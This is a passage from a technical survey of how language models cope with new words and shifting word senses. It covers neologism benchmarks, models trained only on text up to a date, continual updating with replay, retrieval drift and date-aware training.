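A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and it usually breaks an unfamiliar word into several short ones. With the Llama tokenizer, tokens averaged 2.36 characters for words that name new concepts, 2.98 for combinations of familiar parts and 3.24 for old words with new senses.

Short fragments make a word harder to interpret because they carry little meaning. "Doom" and "scrolling" give some idea of what "doomscrolling" means, whereas two-letter pieces give almost none. The model also has to predict every fragment in turn. If the model gives each of a word's four fragments a probability of 1 in 20, the whole word has a probability of 1 in 160,000.

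However, splitting a word into fragments does not by itself lower its probability. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), a study of models trained on old Polish text, points out that a model that predicts all the fragments well gives the word as high a probability as a model with a single token for it. A word missing from the training text gets no token of its own, and the model has not been trained to predict its fragments.

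High perplexity does not always mean poor understanding. Names for new concepts ranked 226 places worse than the other neologisms in the perplexity task, yet models defined and translated them better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because people can combine familiar parts in endless ways, and many of the resulting words are rarely used. The types of neologism therefore differ in frequency as well as structure, and the benchmark does not separate the effects of the two.

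An old word with a new sense has the opposite problem. It had the lowest perplexity of the three types, because the model has seen the word many times, but nearly always in its old sense. Suppose the new sense accounts for one in 1,000 uses in the training text, and the surrounding sentence is 50 times as likely with the new sense as with the old one. The probability of the new sense is still only

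$$\frac{50 \times 0.001}{50 \times 0.001 + 0.999} \approx 4.8\%.$$

If the new sense made up one in 20 uses, the same sentence would raise the probability of that sense to about 72%. A model that has rarely seen the new sense will therefore tend to choose the literal reading even when the context is fairly clear.

The definition scores probably exaggerate this weakness. A person asked "What is ice?" without any context would also describe frozen water. Translation is a fairer test because the sentence provides context, but old words with new senses also had the lowest share of correct translations.

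### Newer models and Korean neologisms

More recently, Lee and colleagues used KoNeoBench to test nine models on Korean words that first appeared in the news between 2019 and 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, performed best.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Mean of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the missing word from five options | 66.2% | 47.3% |
| Recover the source words of a blend or abbreviation | 50.0 (F1) | 26.9 (F1) |
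| Name the word's category, word alone | 53.3% | 37.0% |
| Name the word's category, with a usage example | 62.5% | 50.7% |
| Define the word, word alone | 7.5 out of 10 | 5.9 out of 10 |
| Define the word, with a usage example | 8.7 out of 10 | 7.2 out of 10 |

The first task is harder because one of the wrong options is a neologism that almost fits. When models answered wrongly, they usually chose this option, which suggests that they often recognised the general subject but could not pick out the exact word.

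The source-word task uses only the 396 blends and abbreviations, so its scores are the clearest evidence about words of this type. "Danmato", for example, comes from the Korean for "sweet" and "tomato". GPT-5.4 misread a blend of "hell" and "Kosdaq", a Korean stock market, as "health" plus "doctor". The syllables kept in the blend fit both readings, so knowing how Koreans form blends would not be enough to find the right one.

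KoNeoBench contains no old words with new senses, because Lee and colleagues could not reliably date the first use of a new sense. It therefore cannot show whether newer models still fall back on the literal reading.

The definition scores are inflated. Another model, Google's Gemini, marks each definition out of ten, giving three points for style and two for matching the reference in expressing an attitude, such as mockery or praise, or in expressing none. A neutral definition in good dictionary style could therefore score five points for a neutral word while getting its meaning completely wrong. On 250 definitions by GPT-5.4, Gemini's marks correlated at 0.71 with a lexicographer's but were slightly higher.

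Low scores also don't mean models do worse than ordinary speakers. In a small comparison on 50 words per task, ten linguistics majors did significantly better than GPT-5.4 at filling gaps and recovering source words, but GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from ten other native speakers on either task.

Without a usage example, definition scores were lower for more recent words. Adding an example raised the scores and made this decline smaller, which supports retrieving example sentences when a new word comes up.

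### When the words enter the training data

Tests that use new words become outdated as those words become common and enter the training text of later models. "Doomscrolling" and "long covid" were new to some of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, but a model trained on text from 2026 will have seen both many times. A high score then shows that the model has learned the word, which is useful evidence of retrospective adaptation but doesn't measure how the model handles unfamiliar words. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their word list will go out of date and intend to update it.

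KoNeoBench already has this problem to some extent. Most of the models tested came out after most of its words appeared, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the words' rarity may also contribute to the low scores. The test therefore largely measures how well models learned rare words from their training text. The team is preparing words from 2025, which will be new to more of the models until the next round of training.

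Invented words would avoid this flaw. A tester could make up a word, define it in the prompt and ask the model to use it in a translation or a new sentence. The model cannot have memorised the word, so a correct answer must draw on the definition. If the tester left out the definition, the correct response would be that the word is unfamiliar. GPT-4 gave this response for "falstalgia", a real but rare word for misguided nostalgia, and NEO-BENCH counted it as wrong.

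Neither benchmark includes invented words, which a model can't have seen before, and Lee and colleagues deliberately excluded words coined for a single occasion. Their usage examples are the closest substitute, but an example could either teach the model a new word or help it recall one it had already seen.

Even a model that did well on invented words would have handled only the easier part of the problem, because an invented word has no older meaning to compete with its definition. To imitate what happened to "sick", the tester would have to give a familiar word an invented sense and check whether the model keeps to it in sentences where the usual sense also fits.

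### Older meanings

Testing whether learning new words has made a model lose older senses requires words whose senses have known dates, not just a list of new words. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) combines such a test with training text from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books. The researchers dated books from 1750 to 1940, divided them into five periods and wrote gap-filling sentences labelled with the year a word's sense first appeared.

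One sentence contains "crazy ideas", which uses a sense of "crazy" from 1599, so a model trained on any of the five periods could have learned it. Another contains "the phone was dead", which uses a sense of "dead" from 1882, so a model trained only on earlier books should assign it a low probability. A third uses "down" to mean willing, a sense from 1952, so all the models should assign it a low probability.

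The telephone example also shows how easily factual knowledge can affect such a test. A model trained only on text up to 1850 would handle "phone" poorly whether or not it had learned this sense of "dead". Zheng and colleagues' method would help separate the two problems. If the model gave "dead" a much lower probability than "broken" in the same sentence, and a model trained on later text did not, the word sense would be the more likely cause.

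*Living Machines* (2020) used a method that requires less computation. The researchers started with BERT, a Google model trained on modern English, and trained it further on 19th-century books from four successive periods, producing one model for each period. The four models filled the same gap with different words. The researchers admit that they picked the published example for effect, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how accurate the models are. Some of the predictions could also still reflect modern senses because of BERT's original training.

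### Models trained only up to a date

A time-bounded model avoids this problem because it learns only from text written before a chosen date. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2011 to 2022. Each has 117 million parameters and learned from 2.5 billion tokens of news and Wikipedia. Current Wikipedia articles contain later knowledge, so the researchers rebuilt every page as it stood on 31 December of the model's year.

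They then measured how much later knowledge survives further training on older text. They adapted the 2022 model to earlier years in this way and tested it on the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. Even when adapted to text from two years before a leader took office, the models predicted the name much better than the time-bounded models did. The same was true of "coronavirus" and "COVID-19" in models adapted to years before the pandemic. Further training on old text therefore only partly hid what the model had learned from later text. However, most of this evidence concerns names, and "COVID-19" is the only test item that was clearly a new word.

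Comparing models from different years also requires them to be equally good in other respects. Drinkall and colleagues report nearly constant scores on five standard tests, but on three, every model scored within two points of chance. On a fourth, all twelve models got exactly the same score. Tests this hard for such small models would probably not reveal a difference in quality.

Kocur lists several related projects. ChronoGPT is a series of yearly models from 1999 to 2024, built so that financial forecasters can test their methods on past data with a model that wasn't trained on later events. Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and comes in versions whose training data ends at different dates from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained only on English written before 1913.

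### Keeping later text out

A time-bounded model is only as good as the dates on its training text, and catalogue dates are often wrong. Kocur's project shows how much checking this can take. It began with 298,102 Polish documents dated 1800 to 1918, mostly newspaper and magazine issues. Kocur searched them for signs of later writing before training any model:

- Words such as "hitler" and "gestapo" were enough to exclude a document.
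- Less reliable signs, such as "internet", counted only if the document also mostly used the newer spelling of words like "komisja" (commission), which older texts often spell "komisya".
- References to later years counted only in combination with the newer spelling, because scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a loan agreement from 1908 mentioned 1968 as its final year.
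- Archive records revealed 13 scans of books from modern lending collections, none of which the date field had flagged.

Kocur also read samples by hand to check the word list. This led to the removal of "Stalin", which was a surname in the press of 1914, and "samolot" (aeroplane), which was already in use by 1918. In total, the checks removed 3,733 documents, including 418 duplicates, and reduced the number containing "hitler" from 331 to zero.

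Kocur estimates that later text still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the training data, mostly in literary translations. That is very roughly 1 to 12 million of the collection's 3.1 billion words. Translations are a particular risk for a study of language because they can contain later wording without mentioning later facts. A search for Hitler or computers would miss a Polish version of Proust from the late 1930s, but its wording can still be that of the 1930s.

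### Testing a model on a future we know

A model that stops in 1918 has a future that we can look up. Kocur trained models from scratch on the cleaned text and compared the largest, with 349 million parameters, with two models of modern Polish. All three read sentences in an older style containing either one of 14 terms from before 1919 or one of 14 later terms. The score is the number of bits per byte,

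$$\frac{-\log_2 p}{n},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the text and $n$ is its length in bytes. Lower is better, and the measure allows a fair comparison between models that split words differently.

| Model | Terms before 1919 | Later terms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocur's largest model | 0.886 | 3.947 | 3.061 |
| Bielik (1.6 billion parameters) | 1.390 | 1.263 | −0.127 |
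| papuGaPT2 (124 million parameters) | 1.502 | 1.222 | −0.280 |

For a word of eight bytes, a difference of 3 bits per byte adds up to 24 bits, which means the model gives the word about one 17-millionth of the probability it would have without the difference. The modern models serve as a control. If the later terms were harder to predict in general, all three models would predict them less well, but only the model whose training data stops in 1918 did. Its extra difficulty with later terms exceeds Bielik's by $3.061 - (-0.127) = 3.188$ bits per byte, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.56 to 3.81.

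This test may be circular, because Kocur had used the same later terms to filter the training text. A second test therefore used 14 later words that had not been used in the filtering, including the Polish words for "penicillin", "helicopter" and "supermarket". The model scored 3.997 bits per byte on these, about the same as in the first test.

Results varied widely around the average. The loss was only 0.73 bits per byte for the Polish for "Second World War", because each of its words was ordinary in 1900, but 8.17 for "NKWD" (the Soviet secret police). As in NEO-BENCH, a new expression made of familiar words can be easy to predict even when the model has no information about what it refers to.

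Kocur also had the model continue eight sentences that referred to later events. It wrote that the Berlin Wall fell in 1896, when a building collapsed and killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one. These errors mostly reflect gaps in factual knowledge, but they resemble the literal readings of "forever chemicals" and other new terms. In each case the model used the nearest meaning from its training data, and its writing was fluent enough that a reader who didn't know the facts might not notice the error.

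This experiment measures how unexpected later words are to a model that was not trained on them. It does not test whether the model could use "helicopter" correctly after reading a definition, which would be better evidence of how well it can handle future language.

### Older text in modern models

Kocur's comparison also shows how a modern model, Bielik, handles older usage. On scanned text from the period, his largest model scored 1.150 bits per byte (lower is better) and Bielik scored 1.577, although Bielik has more than four times as many parameters. On literary works from the same era, with spelling modernized by editors, the two nearly tied at 1.091 and 1.109. Old spelling and scanning errors may explain more of Bielik's difficulty than old meanings do. The comparison is rough because the scanned text comes mainly from newspapers and magazines, and Bielik's training data may have included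 some of the literary works.

A model can also be asked to reproduce the spelling of a period. Kocur counted how often each model wrote the newer form in words like "komisja". Under neutral prompts, his largest model used it 27% of the time, close to the 33% in real text from the period, while the modern models Bielik and papuGaPT2 used it 96% and 99% of the time. A heading that described the text as a newspaper article from 1905 in the old spelling made almost no difference to either modern model. Four sample passages in the old spelling lowered the share to 45% for Bielik, 77% for papuGaPT2 and 3% for Kocur's model. Neither modern model had been trained to follow instructions, so a current chatbot might do better with the heading alone.

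## Experiments that update a model after the change

Kocur's models for the Polish of 1900 are separate from the models for modern Polish. A developer who keeps updating a single model wants it to learn new usage without losing the old. In TiC-LM, the largest test of how to do this, Li and colleagues simulated eleven years of monthly updates.

### A new web crawl every month

Li and colleagues divided Common Crawl pages into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained models on them in order. They ran more than 150 experiments with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Every model was first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then updated on each later month, with the remaining tokens divided equally among those months. The longest runs used 440 billion tokens in total, with about 2.9 billion in each update.

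To keep later information out, the researchers removed duplicate pages only within each month and did not use a common quality filter, because its makers had trained it on text from all the months. The tokenizer, released in 2022 and kept the same throughout, is a small exception because its vocabulary may include words that hardly anyone used in 2013.

Each score is a regret, which is a model's log-perplexity on a month of text minus that of the reference model trained on all the months. A regret of 0.08 means the model's perplexity is about 8% higher than the reference model's. The researchers tested twelve models from each run, roughly one per year, and averaged their regrets separately for text from before, during and after the cutoff month.

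### Schedules, replay and penalties

One way to limit forgetting is to change the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In the simplest schedule, the rate rises to the same maximum every month and then falls along a cosine curve. The best maximum was one-thirtieth of the maximum used in the first round of training. A "declining" version also lowers the maximum each month, so later updates change the model less. The researchers also tried a schedule that falls with the square root of time, and an optimiser that averages successive weights instead of following a schedule.

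Replay changes the training text. If an update in month $t$ has a budget of $B$ tokens, a share $\alpha_t$ comes from the new month, and each of the $t-1$ earlier months supplies

$$\frac{(1-\alpha_t)B}{t-1}$$

tokens. With $\alpha_t = 1/t$, every month supplies the same amount. By July 2024, that is only about 26 million tokens per month, including the new one. With $\alpha_t = 1/2$, the new month supplies 1.46 billion tokens and each older month about 13 million.

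The remaining methods add a penalty to the training loss. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that matter for older text:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is a weight after the previous month, $F_i$ estimates how much older predictions depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead penalises differences between the output probabilities of the new model and the previous one.

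The table gives the regrets of the 3-billion-parameter models on general web text after the longest runs. Lower is better.

| Method | Older text | Cutoff month | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same schedule every month | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Declining schedule | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Square-root schedule | 0.067 | −0.007 | 0.146 |
| Averaged weights | 0.063 | −0.004 | 0.147 |
| LwF penalty | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
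| EWC penalty | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, declining schedule | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal replay | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Equal replay, declining schedule | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Some regrets are negative because these models saw 440 billion tokens and the reference model only 220 billion.

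Without replay, every method caused substantial forgetting. The schedule that adapted the model best to new text also caused the most forgetting. EWC reduced forgetting by about a third but made the model worse on new text, and LwF had no visible effect. Half replay removed most of the forgetting but made the model moderately worse on new text. Equal replay removed slightly more, but the new month's share of the training text became so small that the model no longer adapted to it adequately.

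LwF probably failed because it compares the two models on new text, which does little to protect predictions about older text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. The best method in its experiments was a penalty on changed outputs, applied to replayed data.

The replayed data could be the model's own output. A tiny model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks with three-digit numbers, such as addition and sorting, one after another. When it also trained on examples it had generated, it forgot nothing. This could help developers who have to delete old data. However, the experiments do not use text ordered by date, and a model that rarely produces an old word sense would generate few examples of it to replay.

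### How much older text to replay

Even a small amount of replay makes a large difference. The next table shows results from shorter runs of 220 billion tokens, again with 3-billion-parameter models and general web text.

| Share of new text in each update | Older text | Cutoff month | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.161 |
| 90% | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.162 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.164 |
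| 50% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| 30% | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.066 | 0.175 |

Using older text for 10% of each update cut regret on that text by almost half and barely affected the other two scores. Once new text fell below 30% of the update, more replay slowed adaptation without further reducing forgetting. Li and colleagues recommend making new text about half of each update, or slightly more, because this avoids poor results on any one kind of text.

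Early tests would not have revealed how much replay a model needs. The researchers chose their settings using only the first ten months, as a developer in 2014 would have had to. On those months, maximum learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005 gave the same regret on older text, 0.002. After all the updates, the regret was 0.072 at the higher rate and 0.062 at the lower one. Forgetting had built up over years, so the first ten months could not show which rate would limit it better.

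Li and colleagues suggest, as a next step, adapting the share of replayed data during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) also addresses the balance between adaptation and forgetting, and code for its method has been released.

### Updating compared with retraining

As an alternative to updating, Li and colleagues trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, and always used the latest one available. Together, they needed 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as a single updated model. A model updated with half replay and the declining schedule came within 0.001 of their regret on older web text and did better on text from the cutoff month and later. Part of that advantage comes from more frequent updates, since a retrained model can be almost two years old by the time it is replaced.

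The saving from updating a model depends on how often the developer would otherwise retrain from scratch. A single run from scratch on all the months used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model. A developer who needs a good model only in July 2024 would therefore save nothing by starting in 2013. When the updated models also used 220 billion tokens, half replay with the declining schedule had a regret of 0.025 on older text, while the retrained series stayed at −0.003.

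Retraining also kept an advantage on a set of 22 standard tasks that do not depend on the date. The final retrained model scored 50.6, compared with 50.1 for the model updated with half replay but no declining schedule and 49.3 for the model updated with both. The updated models may have scored lower because they learned so much from a single month in 2013.

### Different on the past, similar on the future

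On general web text, the methods differ much more in how well they retain older text than in how well they predict later text. In the longest runs, regret ranges from 0.082 to −0.003 on older text, but only from 0.145 to 0.166 on later text. On later text, the best method has about 16% higher perplexity than the reference model, and the worst has about 18%.

The methods differ slightly on later text because some fit the latest text better than others. They rank in exactly the same order by regret on the cutoff month and by regret on later text, and there is no sign that any of them learned something else that helps.

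These results show that choosing a better way to update a model after the change still leaves most of the loss on future text. Prospective adaptation may still be possible, because none of these methods was designed for it. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss a different method could remove. Some of it must come from events and names that no model could have predicted. The averages also include text written up to ten years after the cutoff, and the methods may differ more on text from the following month.

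### Mathematics, Stack Overflow and code documentation

The best amount of replay depends on the subject. Li and colleagues tested the models on accepted answers from a mathematics question site and from Stack Overflow, a programming question site. They also used the documentation of the software libraries NumPy (from 1995) and PyTorch (from 2016). The table compares updates without replay to updates with equal replay, both with the same learning-rate schedule every month. Each cell gives the regret on older text, text from around the cutoff and later text.

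| Test | No replay | Equal replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.048 / 0.030 / 0.013 | −0.025 / −0.025 / −0.022 |
| NumPy | 0.054 / 0.070 / 0.065 | 0.035 / 0.038 / 0.041 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.017 / 0.045 / 0.142 | 0.039 / 0.087 / 0.176 |
| PyTorch | −0.020 / −0.002 / 0.175 | 0.106 / 0.119 / 0.238 |

Replay improved all three scores for mathematics and NumPy and worsened all three for Stack Overflow and PyTorch. The most useful crawls for mathematics were from before February 2016. Models without replay got better at NumPy until 2016 and then gradually got worse, because the relevant pages were more common in the early crawls. For PyTorch, equal replay uses part of every update to train on crawls from before the library existed.

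The mathematics result has little to do with changes in language. Without replay, regret was lower on later answers than on older ones, which would be strange if mathematical writing had changed much. It would make sense if the early models, which count towards the score on later text, had been trained on more mathematics.

The choice of updating method also makes more difference to performance on future text when the subject changes quickly. Across the methods, regret on later PyTorch documentation ranges from 0.171 to 0.261, a spread about four times as wide as on general web text. Methods that gave more weight to recent text generally did better. But the PyTorch score includes models with cutoffs in 2014 and 2015, before PyTorch came out, so it partly measures how well a model handles a library that was absent from its training data.

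Replay made less difference on Wikipedia, where the researchers scored only proper nouns, in passages that had changed since the previous copy of the encyclopedia and in passages that had not. With the declining schedule, adding half replay lowered regret on older unchanged passages from 0.010 to 0.007, compared with a drop from 0.058 to −0.002 on older web text. Even without replay, models often predicted a month's Wikipedia passages best after several more years of updates.

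Regret on older web text probably overstates how much useful knowledge a model has lost, because later crawls still contain most of the same facts and page layout affects ordinary perplexity. It also doesn't measure how many old word senses the model has lost, because no test in TiC-LM isolates them.

The closest thing to a test of language change uses answers from a site where people ask about English usage. The updating methods had regrets of 0.026 to 0.035 on the older answers and 0.068 to 0.075 on the later ones, so the choice of method made little difference. But an answer about grammar can stay correct for decades, so this is weak evidence about new words or senses.

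### Aligning old examples with a new period

A developer can also adapt the labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. *Back to the Future* (Bjerva, Kouw and Augenstein, 2019) presents an early method of this kind. Its example is "Bert", which in research papers used to be a person's name and is now mostly the name of Google's model BERT. A classifier trained on older papers would keep labelling it as a person.

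The researchers turned texts from both periods into vectors with the same unchanged BERT model. For each period, they found the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. If the columns of $C_{\text{old}}$ and $C_{\text{new}}$ hold these directions, the matrix that best maps one set onto the other is

$$M = C_{\text{old}}^{\top}\, C_{\text{new}}.$$

They projected the old examples onto $C_{\text{old}}$, multiplied them by $M$, and trained a classifier on the product. They then projected the new texts onto $C_{\text{new}}$ and classified them.

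This can correct a shift that affects all texts alike, but not one that moves people's names in one direction and software names in another. The researchers therefore also aligned each class separately, using up to ten labelled examples per class from the new period. They gave each of the other new texts the provisional label of its nearest labelled example, and moved the centre of each old class to the centre of the matching new one.

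The first task was to predict from abstracts whether conferences had accepted papers. A classifier trained on the previous year's labels averaged 53.8% accuracy. Alignment without new labels lowered this to 52.1%, while alignment by class raised it to 68.1%. Alignment by class also raised the F1 score for finding names in tweets from 56.9 to 68.8, but raised the score for judging whether tweets supported or denied a rumour only from 37.0 to 38.7.

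In the first task, extra labels alone do not explain the gain, because training on all years, including the test year, reached only 58.8%. But the scores were erratic. Alignment without new labels was correct for 14.7% of papers from 2011 and 76.3% of papers from 2013. BERT was released after all the test texts, so these experiments do not show whether the method works when the new usage is absent from the underlying model's training data.

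The method adapts the classifier to newer text by making old examples resemble new ones, but Bjerva and colleagues did not test it on older text after adaptation. They note that if a class forms one cluster in the old period and several in the new one, there is no unique way to align them. This limitation matters for retention because a word that gains a sense and keeps its old one could cause it.

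### A separate model for each period

If training on new text overwrites older usage, a developer could train a new model for each period and keep the earlier ones. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six models of 480 million parameters, each on two years of web text from between 2013 and 2024. They called these models experts. A question about 2016 goes only to the experts for 2013–2014 and 2015–2016, and the system combines their predictions:

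$$p(x) = \sum_{k \le q} a_k\, p_k(x).$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability that expert $k$ gives to the next token $x$, $q$ is the period of the question, and the weights $a_k$ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or a small network can set them for each input. In a third version, the researchers trained that network together with the expert for each document's period.

This design almost guarantees that the system retains older usage, because an expert for 2025–2026 can be added without changing the others. But each expert learns from less text. On eight general tests, a single model trained on all the text averaged 52.5%. The best version of the combined system averaged 49.6%, about the same as picking the best single expert for each test.

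The combined system was about three percentage points more accurate than standard models with 3 billion parameters on 10,063 questions whose correct answers depend on the year. Faro and colleagues stress that their experts are much smaller, but six of them total 2.9 billion parameters. They also gave their system the year as a separate setting, while the standard models received it in the question. A fairer test of separate experts would give both systems the year in the same way.

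The questions cover dated facts, so they provide little evidence about language. In the vectors of the 2019–2020 expert, "coronavirus" was closest to "lockdown" and "face mask", but those associations come from events. The training periods are also based on when pages were crawled rather than when they were written, so even the newest expert has learned from many older pages.

Averaging can also make the system slow to adopt a new sense. Suppose the newest expert gives the new sense of a word a probability of 60% and the five older ones give it 2% each. With equal weights, the combined probability is

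$$\frac{0.60 + 5 \times 0.02}{6} \approx 12\%.$$

A network that gives more weight to the newest expert could correct this, but it would have to identify which inputs use the new sense, and their date alone is not enough to do so.

### Looking up new words

Retrieval adds a web page or a definition to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it cannot make the model forget, whereas continued training on the test stream or on the model's own labels can. When given an article containing the answer, Lazaridou and colleagues' older model did as well as the newer one. Usage examples helped models define the Korean neologisms in Lee and colleagues' study. Neither study tested whether retrieving a word's new meaning makes a model misread the word where the old meaning applies.

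The search system, which has to find the right page first, can also be out of date. Many systems use one model to turn both queries and pages into vectors, then return the pages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, a review of such systems, that the vectors keep reflecting the period of the model's training text. Their examples include "corona" and "vaccine", whose contexts changed abruptly in 2020. A model may also place an unfamiliar term near unrelated ones, so a search for a new word can return pages about something else.

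Keyword search avoids part of this problem because it can match a word it has never seen. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two, for example by adding the scores after putting them on the same scale:

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{vector score} + (1-a) \times \text{keyword score}.$$

In cited work by Shehata and colleagues, a weight $a$ of about 0.5 was a good general choice, with less weight on vectors when exact terms matter. This should help someone look up "doomscrolling", but it is less useful for an old word with a new sense. For example, a keyword search for "ice" will mostly return pages about frozen water, even if the user is asking about petrol cars in charging spots.

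### When the index no longer matches the model

Updating the search model causes another problem, because the system computes its page vectors in advance and stores them in an index. After an update, it compares queries encoded by the new model with page vectors from the old one. In *Query Drift Compensation*, Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this mismatch by training a search model on five datasets in turn. They indexed each dataset's pages right after training on that dataset.

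On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, the search score was 71.5 out of 100 right after training and 59.1 after two more updates. The obvious solution is to compute all the page vectors again, but that means processing millions of pages after every update. Goswami and colleagues instead estimated how far the update had moved the average query. Let $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ be the search model before and after the update. For $N$ queries $q_i$ from the new training data, the average shift is

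$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[f_{\text{new}}(q_i) - f_{\text{old}}(q_i)\right].$$

When a query concerns an older collection, the system subtracts $\Delta$ from the query's vector before searching. After several updates, it subtracts the sum of the shifts.

| Method | Average search score |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 43.0 |
| Updated model, old index | 49.4 |
| Updated model, new index | 50.1 |
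| Updated model, old index, corrected queries | 53.5 |
| The same, with a penalty on changed vectors | 54.1 |
| One model trained on all five datasets at once | 54.1 |

Building a new index helped surprisingly little. The updated model had become worse at representing the older pages, and its page vectors had moved further than its query vectors. The old index keeps the page vectors made when the model represented those pages best. Correcting the queries raised the HotpotQA score to 67.5, recovering about two thirds of the loss. The model's score on the newest dataset stayed at 34.4, because queries for that dataset need no correction.

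These updates switch between subjects and tasks, not periods of time, and the system has to know which collection a query belongs to. A library with a separate index for each decade could meet that condition, but a general web search usually could not. The correction also moves every query by the same amount. If an update changes the vector for "sick" but barely changes the others, subtracting the average shift will not restore the old meaning. The researchers tried up to 20 shifts for different groups of queries, which improved scores by at most 0.7 points, but their datasets contain few changes of this kind.

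## Experiments that prepare a model before the change

Updating a model requires text that already reflects the change. Other experiments train a model only on text from before a set date and try to lower its error on later text. A method for doing this is useful only if it does better than simply training on the most recent data.

A method may pass this test without having predicted any change. Suppose an ordinary model makes 10% errors on text from its own period and 20% on text from two years later. A model with errors of 8% and 18% is better overall, but its error rate rises by the same 10 points. One with errors of 10% and 16% decays more slowly, either because it relies on features that last or because it predicted some of the changes. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers have to look at cases where the right answer changed and check whether the model gave the new answer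 without having seen it in training.

### Adding the date to each text

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, gave a language model the date as an input, as the theory of prospective learning suggests. They started with T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, and trained it further on a million news articles per year from 2010 to 2018. A program hid a name or a date in each sentence for the model to restore, and put the article's year at the start, as in "year: 2014". The model therefore learned $p(y \mid x, t)$ instead of $p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the hidden phrase, $x$ is the rest of the sentence and $t$ is the year.

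"Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" should end with Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. Without the year, the model is trained on conflicting answers and has to divide its probability between them.

The researchers compared this dated model with an undated one trained on the same articles, and with nine models each trained on a single year. They tested the models on news from 2019 and 2020, and on fill-in questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a team. For those two years, they used only the 2018 model from the yearly set.

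| Model | Perplexity, 2010–2018 | Perplexity, 2019–2020 | Hidden names and dates, 2019–2020 (F1) | Changing facts, 2019–2020 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, all years | 11.68 | 14.37 | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| Yearly models | 13.62 | 23.30 | 26.7 | 21.8 |
| Dated, all years | 11.33 | 13.58 | 29.5 | 22.2 |

The dated model did better on later text than the model trained only on 2018, the latest year. However, the 2018 model trained for as many steps on a ninth of the articles, so it saw each article about nine times as often and may have memorised too much detail. The undated model is a better control because it differs from the dated model only in not being given the year. Adding the year lowered perplexity by 3.0% on text from the training years and by 5.5% on later text. A little over half of the gain on later text therefore comes from the model being better in general, and the rest from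 its performance decaying more slowly.

None of the models could predict facts that changed after the training period. Dhingra and colleagues explain that the dated model did better because it kept giving the 2018 answer where that answer was still right, which slowed its decline in performance. Adding older articles to the training data did not help. When training started in 2004 instead of 2010, the dated model's score for predicting hidden names and dates in 2019 and 2020 fell from 29.5 to 28.8.

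### Knowing which answers will expire

A model that cannot predict a new answer may still learn which answers are likely to change. To test this, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and advanced the year one at a time to 2029. The dated model's confidence in the 2018 answer fell faster for questions that had more than one answer between 2010 and 2020 than for those with only one.

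They also wrote 86 sentences about the future, each ending in a city or a country. The Space Needle will be in Seattle next year, but the NBA All-Star Game moves. They measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities $p_i$ for the possible places:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one place and about 7.6 if it considers 200 cities equally likely. Entropy should be higher for events that move often and rise faster for them as the year advances.

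Both models trained on all years ranked the sentences correctly, with the most uncertainty about answers that change often. The dated model's uncertainty about stable answers stayed nearly constant until 2022 and then rose, even for landmarks. It therefore treated these answers as stable for only a few years past its training data. The test is small, the researchers chose the sentences themselves, and entropy also depends on how many answers are plausible.

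The model has a limited kind of foresight because it learned from past changes how quickly each kind of fact expires. But every hidden phrase in the study was a name or a date, so the results concern facts rather than language. A similar test for language would check whether a model becomes less certain about slang than about ordinary words as the year moves forward.

Adding dates also reduced the training needed for later updates. The researchers trained the models further on a mix of articles from 2019 and earlier years. When half the examples came from 2019, the model with dates needed 10,000 more steps to match one trained from scratch for 300,000. The model with dates lost little accuracy on the older years as long as new articles made up no more than 60% of the mix, whereas the model without dates lost accuracy on them at every mix the researchers tried. Dates probably help because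 the model can store a new answer under a new year without overwriting the old one.

For word meanings, the year would separate old from new less cleanly, because people still use the old sense of "sick" in new reviews.

### Time vectors between two periods

Another group of methods works on a model's weights instead of its text. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned T5 on text from a single period $t$ and subtracted the original weights:

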